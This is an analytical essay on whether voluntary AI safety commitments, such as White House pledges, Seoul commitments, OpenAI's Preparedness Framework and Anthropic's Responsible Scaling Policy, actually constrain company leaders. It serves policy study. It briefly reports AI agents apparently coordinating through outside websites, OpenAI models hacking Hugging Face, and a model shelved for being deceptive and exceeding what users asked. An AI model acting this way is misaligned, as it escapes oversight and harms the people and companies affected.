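# Do voluntary safety commitments constrain the leaders of AI companies? The evidence, with OpenAI's capped-profit structure as the main test

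## What would make a voluntary safety commitment binding?

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety that no law required a company to make. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made many, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities before release, hold back models that fail, limit what investors can earn and set aside computing power for safety research. Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to the European Union's AI Act, and calls voluntary commitments the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most advanced models. So it matters whether these promises change what executives do when keeping them is expensive.

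OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best test because it has tried nearly every kind of commitment. It began in 2015 as a charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can, benefits all of humanity. It later took money from investors but capped their profits, and gave a nonprofit board the power to dismiss Sam Altman, its chief executive. It also set up safety teams and wrote a policy on dangerous models.

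### Four devices

The least binding commitment is the public pledge, a statement of intent that a company signs or announces, often alongside its rivals. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises to the White House on testing, security and openness. Twenty companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Companies still make such statements. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people.

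A safety framework is more detailed. It is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded, has the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company tests a model, and if the results cross a threshold, it holds back release, and sometimes development, until certain protections are in place. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model named Astra, so it slowed work on the model until it had the safeguards its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

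Corporate structure works differently, by changing who holds power in the company. Under OpenAI's capped-profit structure of 2019 to 2025, a nonprofit controlled the business and investors could earn only a fixed multiple of their money. The business is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. Fortune (2025) reported that a four-person Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board can halt a release it finds unsafe. A company chooses such a structure freely, but corporate and charity law may then give outsiders some power over the company, while a pledge gives them almost none.

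The last mechanism is an internal safety team, whose employees look for dangers and may have a budget, computing power or a say over releases. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in 2026 that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. He was speaking at the trial of a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, listed separate groups for guardrails, for the Preparedness Framework and for alignment, the work of making models behave in line with human values. A safety team can constrain executives because it sees the test results first and its members can object, resign or speak out. But executives can cut the team's resources or close it.

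### Keeping a promise and being bound by it

A company can keep a safety commitment that doesn't constrain it, so checking whether companies kept their word is the wrong test, or at least a very incomplete one. If a company promises a month of safety testing before releasing a product, but its engineers need two months to fix the product anyway, the company will keep its promise without delaying the release.

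A commitment is *binding* when it makes leaders act differently from how they would have acted without it, and they lose something by doing so. International lawyers distinguish compliance from effectiveness in the same way. In *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, Timothy Meyer (2014) calls a law effective when it is a "but-for" cause of what a state does. His example of compliance without effectiveness is Russia under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The treaty measured cuts in emissions against 1990 levels. Russia's emissions had fallen enormously since then because the Soviet economy had collapsed, so Russia had already made its cuts by the time it ratified the treaty.

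Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that high compliance doesn't show that an agreement changed behavior. In their example, a school board member cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent, finds no more wrong notes at fifteen concerts than in a district that cut nothing, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the orchestras switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign those they expect to keep. Judging a promise therefore requires knowing its *depth*, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. AI companies write their own promises, so they have at least as much freedom to choose ones that require little change.

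Conversely, Meyer warns against inferring from a breach that a rule had no effect. Suppose a company would have tested for one month without a promise, promises six months, and tests for four. It has broken its word, but the promise added three months of testing. A list of broken commitments therefore doesn't by itself show that commitments are ineffective, although people often read it that way.

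Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its promise. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from what the signer was doing when it signed, or from the trend before then. For companies, we can also look at what rivals without the same promise did and what executives wrote to each other while deciding. The useful evidence comes from times when keeping the promise required a sacrifice, because a company that gives up nothing by complying might have acted the same way without the promise.

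### The commitment problem

A sincere promise can fail because incentives change between making it and having to keep it, even if the same person does both. A laboratory with no product gives up little by promising not to release a dangerous one. Years later, when it has customers, investors and a competitor a few weeks behind, keeping the same promise may cost it a great deal of money.

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic account of how people make commitments binding. It treats a commitment as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Declaring that $16,000 is the limit achieves little, since the seller knows the buyer would go higher. But the buyer can change their own incentives by making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which they forfeit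 $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost them $22,000, more than it is worth to them, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

A promise needs a means of enforcement whenever one side will later have a reason to break it. Schelling remarks that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. Nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued, so being open to lawsuits allows the company to make promises that others will rely on. How binding a safety commitment is depends on how specific it is, who can see a breach, who can punish a breach, and who can rewrite the commitment.

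Specificity matters because nobody can show that a company has broken a vague promise. Schelling, writing about threats, advises leaving as little room as possible for discretion. He gives the example of an American agency that announced in 1950 that it would allot more aid to European countries with sound policies. The plan was not believable because the agency had never fixed the base amounts, so no one could have told afterwards whether a country had received a reward. Some of the White House pledges have the same weakness. The companies agreed to release model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "only when intended". Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that the text gives no details on how a company should decide when release is intended. The text also does not explain how the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model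 to find its faults, should affect a decision to release.

Even a precise commitment is weak if only the company that made it can check it. AI companies run most of the decisive tests themselves and choose what to publish, so only a few employees may know whether a model crossed a threshold. This could be changing a little at OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

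The biggest difference between a pledge and a contract is that usually no one can sue a company for breaking a pledge it signed at a summit, as a lender could over an unpaid loan. The company risks only its reputation with customers, staff, governments and the press. Schelling thought reputation could strongly constrain people, but only if the public learns both what they promised and what they did, and if they have future dealings to protect. The second condition may hold less well in AI than elsewhere, because an executive who believes the next model will decide the whole race has less reason to worry about being trusted later.

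Schelling noted that the seller could get the house buyer's bet called off by finding the third party and paying them a modest sum. A company with a safety framework can usually release itself without paying anyone, and several companies have loosened their frameworks in this way. But a policy on machines that do not yet exist will contain mistakes, and a rule that nobody could amend might be worse than none. Whether a framework binds a company therefore depends on who must agree to an amendment and whether they would gain from it too.

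### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how these properties interact. A company has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain test, and its best new model fails. Delaying the release would cost $400 million. If the company releases the model anyway, outsiders notice with probability 0.3, and the company then loses $500 million through lost customers, fines and resignations. The expected penalty is 0.3 × $500 million, or $150 million, which is less than the cost of delay, so leaders who care only about money would break the promise. If the probability of notice were 0.9, the expected penalty would be $450 million and they would keep the promise. The expected penalty equals the cost of delay at a probability of 0.8.

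Now let the leaders rewrite the policy before the release, at a cost of $100 million in bad press and annoyed staff.

| Chance that outsiders notice a breach | Cost of keeping the promise | Expected cost of breaking it | Cost of rewriting it first | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $400 million | $150 million | $100 million | Rewrite |
| 0.9 | $400 million | $450 million | $100 million | Rewrite |

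Leaders will keep a promise only if the cost of keeping it (*C*) is smaller than both the expected loss from breaking it (*pL*) and the cost of rewriting it (*R*). Here *p* is the chance that someone notices the breach, and *L* is the loss that follows if they do. Vague wording and secrecy lower *p*, the lack of anyone able to punish the company lowers *L*, and the leaders' sole control of the text lowers *R*. Any one of these can be enough to make the commitment fail. If *R* is $100 million, the leaders will keep the promise only when doing so costs less than that, and better monitoring won't raise that limit.

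*C* can also change. In a model of tariff treaties, Downs and colleagues find that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the promised cuts get deeper. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain one deeper than about 37 percent. Growth in a company's revenue can have the same effect as deeper cuts, because a penalty that restrained a small laboratory may be trivial to a large one, even if the promise stays the same.

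Some executives are afraid of what they are building and would delay a frightening model even if they had not promised to. The delay benefits everyone else, but the promise is not binding in such cases.

### The problem of unseen evidence

Outsiders see a skewed sample of these companies' decisions, because a release that goes ahead despite a promise is public and usually draws a complaint, while one that a promise stopped may leave no public trace. The public learned that the SSC had twice formally requested delays to models because Kolter testified under oath. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the slowing of Astra in August 2026 may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over hacking risks,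 but outsiders can't tell how many private cases there have been, if any.

When a company visibly stops a release, it can also be hard to tell whether a safety commitment was the reason. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed, after a newspaper had broken the story, that it would not release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked of it. Those are safety failings, but they are also reasons customers might not want the product, so a company with no safety commitments might have shelved it too.

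Breaches stay hidden as well as restraint, so the bias runs in both directions. In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI when it had learned that its AI agents might have used outside websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed the incidents. Published documents alone will not show whether companies keep their commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, but could not determine from published material whether the companies followed them. It also acknowledges that a company with fewer public promises may have stronger internal processes.

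Departing employees' accounts are also skewed, probably toward the arguments that safety staff lost. Some people who resign over safety speak publicly, but salaries, shares and duties of confidentiality discourage those who stay from doing so, and a researcher who won an argument about a release has little reason to write about it. Official accounts leave out most arguments. Sworn testimony and messages from the time of a decision deserve more weight than either kind of account.

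### OpenAI events, 2015 to 2026

- **December 2015:** OpenAI starts as a nonprofit research laboratory.
- **April 2018:** It publishes its Charter, a statement of principles for developing AGI.
- **March 2019:** It creates the capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control.
- **July 2023:** It joins the White House pledges and announces the Superalignment team, for controlling AI smarter than people.
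- **November 2023:** The nonprofit's board dismisses Altman, who returns within a week.
- **December 2023:** OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework.
- **May 2024:** It dissolves the Superalignment team.
- **September 2024:** The SSC becomes a board oversight committee with power to delay releases, The Decoder reports.
- **December 2024:** OpenAI proposes a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control.
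- **May 2025:** It gives up that plan and says that the nonprofit will keep control.
- **October 2025:** The recapitalization ends the profit cap, on conditions that California and Delaware obtained.
- **May 2026:** A jury sides with OpenAI against Musk, who plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
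- **August 2026:** It slows development of Astra under the Preparedness Framework.
- **9 September 2026:** The safety researcher Paul Christiano joins the nonprofit's board, as the critics' page *OpenAI Report Card* notes.
- **28 September 2026:** OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra.
- **16 November 2026:** It announces the first assessments by outside organisations working inside the company.

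## How far do companies keep their published pledges?

The White House pledges of July 2023 are easier to check than most, because they are fairly old and many companies agreed to much the same text. Eight more companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, searched the public documents of all sixteen for evidence that they had kept their pledges. The companies scored a little over 50% on average, and OpenAI scored highest.

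### Scoring the White House pledges

The text contains eight commitments. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, using the wording of the pledges themselves.

| Commitment | Indicators | Example of what earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | Outside testers attack the company's models |
| Information sharing | 4 | The company shares information with governments |
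| Protecting model weights | 3 | It has a program to detect insider threats |
| Reports from outsiders | 2 | Its rewards for finding bugs cover AI systems |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | It watermarks images or records their origin |
| Public reporting | 7 | It publishes its safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | It empowers its trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | It supports training for students and workers |

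A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. It got zero if the researchers found no relevant documents or the documents gave too little detail. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole group settled the rest.

OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Different versions of the paper put the average at 52%, 53% or 54%, while the company scores add up to 252 of 480 points, or 52.5%.

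The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, about 25 points more than the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues doubt that time explains the gap. They suspect that the pledges were closer to what the first seven were already doing. If so, the pledges may have changed the highest-scoring companies the least. Downs and colleagues found the same selection problem in treaties.

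The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, yet the average score was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The body of the paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but this doesn't fit the individual scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and Amazon and Google can only have earned one each. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 17%.)

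### What the scores measure

The study measures what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues left out news reports, leaks and outside analysis, partly for fairness, so each company's score depends on what it chooses to publish. But only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that had excellent security for its model weights but never discussed it would score zero in that area, the same as a company with no security. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

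Points can also be too easy to earn. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated content, many of them because they make no audio or image models and had nothing to mark. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do. Companies want to advertise their models' abilities anyway, so this part of the promise probably changed very little.

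OpenAI can therefore lead the table and still be the main reason to doubt that voluntary commitments constrain a company's leaders. It publishes a lot, which earns points in the study. None of the indicators measures whether a company delayed a product or gave up revenue. They also don't cover the promises that made OpenAI unusual, such as the cap on investors' profits and the nonprofit board's power to dismiss the chief executive. One of the five points that OpenAI missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams, which bears more directly on who has power inside the company than most of the points it won.

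Journalists who looked beyond the companies' own documents reported less favorable results. A year after the first pledges, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer, in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that most companies were technically meeting most commitments but often implementing them weakly. For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders for finding flaws, but OpenAI's reward program excluded problems with its models, and those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought the pledge was worded so vaguely that even such a program arguably complied. Wang and colleagues, using evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI both available points for its rewards.

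There is a similar gap in testing. OpenAI earned every point for red-teaming, but Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, a model it released in May 2024, into a single week. An OpenAI whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. If that account is right, OpenAI kept its promise to test but limited the testing to fit the launch date, which a yes-or-no indicator can't capture.

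Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. The White House asked for neither, so even a perfect score could not have shown that the pledges changed what companies did.

### The Seoul deadline

In the next big set of promises, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and the steps it would take to stay below that level. The companies had to publish the details before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

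Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit, so they had little left to do to meet the deadline. The deadline seems to have had more effect on other companies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, within days of the French summit, and that timing is hard to explain without the promise. This is some of the better evidence that a pledge caused companies to act, although writing a policy document takes a large company little effort.

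Other signatories published late or not at all. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft in February 2025 and finished its framework that August. Four companies had joined the original sixteen, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts only twelve with published policies, leaving eight of the twenty without one. Two of the eight are significant developers: Mistral, the leading European company, and Z.ai of China. Neither had published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

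### Late and missing safety reports

Companies have also been late with model cards, or system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

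Whether these companies broke their promises depends on the exact wording. The White House pledges of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any on the market. If that meant the market at the time of a model's release, rather than in July 2023, GPT-4.1 was arguably exempt in 2025. Google has a weaker case for exemption, because it was presenting Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and people were already using it. xAI had never signed the White House pledges. It had signed the Seoul commitments, which asked companies to be transparent about how they carried out their promises but set no deadline for reporting on each model.

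Keeping the pledges in these cases would have required only small sacrifices. Google could have kept to the spirit of its promise by holding the model for three weeks or writing the card sooner. It did neither, which suggests that it expected little punishment for being late. But Google did eventually publish the card, and it might not have without the pledge and the criticism that followed. As Meyer pointed out about treaties, a rule can have some effect even when it is broken.

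The tests described in a report can also come too late, even if the report is published on time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that some external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. If employees could cause harm with a model, or the model could act on the company's own systems, a test completed just before public release comes after the first weeks of risk.

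### Independent scorecards in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the broadest comparison of companies. The July 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, outside tests and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 2.0 for a C, and averaged them by area and then overall.

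The table compares these results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Seoul commitments | Framework by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | Signed | Published |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | Signed | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Signed | Published |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | Signed | Published |
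| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | Signed | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not included | 0.87 | Not signed | None |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | Signed | Published |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | Not signed | None |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | Signed | None |

OpenAI ranks second here, with a score between a C and a C+. The reviewers liked the breadth of its risk assessments but objected that its leaders can override its internal safety advisers. OpenAI also told the institute that no written rule requires it to notify any outside body about a serious incident. Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI the point for sharing information with the government because it had an agreement allowing a federal institute to test its models. The two findings are compatible, since an agreement about tests doesn't oblige a company to report a serious incident.

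xAI has published a framework and still scores below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none. The reviewers found that nothing in xAI's framework connects crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release. By contrast, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C to B- between the two editions, even though it had weakened its promise to pause development in the meantime. One reviewer thought that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grade could rise anyway because reviewers also credited Anthropic's detailed definitions, thresholds and plans for outside review. A company can thus improve its score by describing its procedures better while promising to give up less.

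The index has other weaknesses as a measure of kept promises. The institute can't verify what companies tell it and assumes official reports are truthful. One indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey, and another rewards them for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. An endorsement is better evidence of agreement with campaigners than of safety practice. Small changes between editions mean little, because the institute has added indicators and the panel has changed.

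The institute's section on safety frameworks is also not fully independent of the other main scorecard, the assessment of twelve frameworks by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI. SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence. If a framework scores poorly on both, that is partly because of this overlap.

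### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

None of these scorecards can show whether signing a pledge makes a company safer than it would otherwise have been. Testing that requires a comparison with companies that didn't sign, and a measure of harm that the companies don't control. Both were available for the American chemical industry in the 1990s, and King and Lenox used them in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* to test a program called Responsible Care.

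The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body for chemical companies, created the program in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of the industry rose from 40% to 58%. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

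The codes specified what companies should work on but not how much they had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, with no outside check required. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short.

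From 1987, American factories reported their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit. A facility's score was its emissions minus this estimate. They averaged the scores across each firm's facilities, giving more weight to larger ones, and measured how this average changed from year to year.

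The firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter model that compares each firm with itself over time. That model can estimate the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left after 1990. So the study gives fairly good evidence that the program didn't speed up its members' improvement, and much weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

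Over the same decade, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at their old pace. Without that comparison, the association could have cited its members' falling emissions as proof of success, and the claim would have been hard to contradict. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped indirectly, by drawing critics' attention to firms outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

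The AI pledges resemble Responsible Care in design. Companies joined under public pressure, set their own targets, mostly assess themselves, and face no fines for failing. King and Lenox thought such a program can act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless companies look alike. Wang and colleagues' results give some reason for the same worry, because sixteen very different companies could all claim to support the White House pledges.

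But the Responsible Care result can't be applied directly to AI. Most leading Western developers have signed the Seoul commitments, so there is no good group of non-signatories to compare them with. Among the five lowest scorers in the 2026 index, the three signatories and two non-signatories average about the same (0.62 and 0.67), but five companies are far too few to settle the question, and both non-signatories are Chinese companies working under different laws. AI also lacks an equivalent of the toxic release reports. Factory emissions can be measured every year, but the disasters that AI frameworks are meant to prevent may happen once or never.

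Nuclear power is a more hopeful comparison. American reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies, as AI does, but unlike AI companies, the operators faced limited competition because of government regulation, and a federal regulator backed the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of an operator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people outside the industry who can see what a company is doing.

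By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recalls that a federal report credited the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. King thinks effective programs need impartial checks on compliance, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. AI companies face some of that pressure, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that almost none of the nine it assessed had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

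## What happens when a safety policy becomes costly to keep?

Most of the White House and Seoul pledges are easy to keep, but a safety framework can be much harder to keep because it may require a company to hold back its best model. Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their frameworks as their models approached the thresholds with the most burdensome rules, though both have also held models back.

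### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with each level requiring better protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

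In October 2024, Anthropic kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" but made many of the details more flexible, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did, except that a footnote in the 2024 text let Anthropic consider lower safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

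Anthropic also admitted some small breaches that October. According to the version history published by Anthropic (2026), the company had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the risk had been minimal, and lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but it shows how easily Anthropic could loosen a rule it had broken.

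The policy faced a harder test in spring 2025. Anthropic was preparing Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, so it needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It changed the policy twice before the launch. On 31 March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. On 14 May it narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government, but now it excluded every sophisticated insider, including one acting alone.

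Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. It defended the narrower standard by arguing that an attacker seeking help with a weapon would more likely jailbreak the model than steal it, and that few employees could steal it. This is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic was the only judge of it, and accepted it about a week before the requirement took effect. Outsiders don't know whether the company would have failed the older standard and had to delay the launch.

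Switching on ASL-3 was still an act of restraint. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous material. They use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic applied them as a precaution, without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had led it to develop better classifiers. This is the company's own account, and some rivals built similar classifiers under different policies. Anthropic might therefore have built them eventually without the promise, though the policy probably made it act sooner. But Anthropic also described the costs of ASL-3 as "reasonable", so we can't infer from this case what it would do if the costs were severe.

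### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new version moves the most demanding safeguards into the industry list, and Anthropic warns that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic no longer promises to stop if its safeguards fall behind while rivals carry on.

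Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others trained models with weak protections, the others would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic thought the result could be "a world that is less safe". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

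Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The United States government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to reach the highest security levels. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later ASLs loosely enough to pass them, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for withdrawing the promise openly instead.

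The timing suggests that the change had practical stakes. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risk of misaligned models, which Anthropic published anyway. It would not have required a pause, but higher thresholds had stricter requirements.

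### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Version 3 retains some promises that depend on competitors. These promises concern "highly capable" models, a term tied to automated AI research. Under version 3.4, of July 2026, a model could qualify by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at twice its normal rate, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years' normal progress, an 81-fold gain.

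| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their protection | Yes, until it does |
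| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no significant lead, and one careless competitor releases it from the promise to match the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so the promises mostly cover conditions he doesn't expect.

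In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

### Risk reports, outside review and the Trust

Version 3 replaces the pause mainly with disclosure requirements. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has about sixty pages on misalignment in high-stakes settings alone.

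Anthropic must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". It has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, nearly three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also added a plan that month to produce a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

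Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a reader needs to judge the risk. They see a nearly complete version, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their disagreements. The testing organization METR did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

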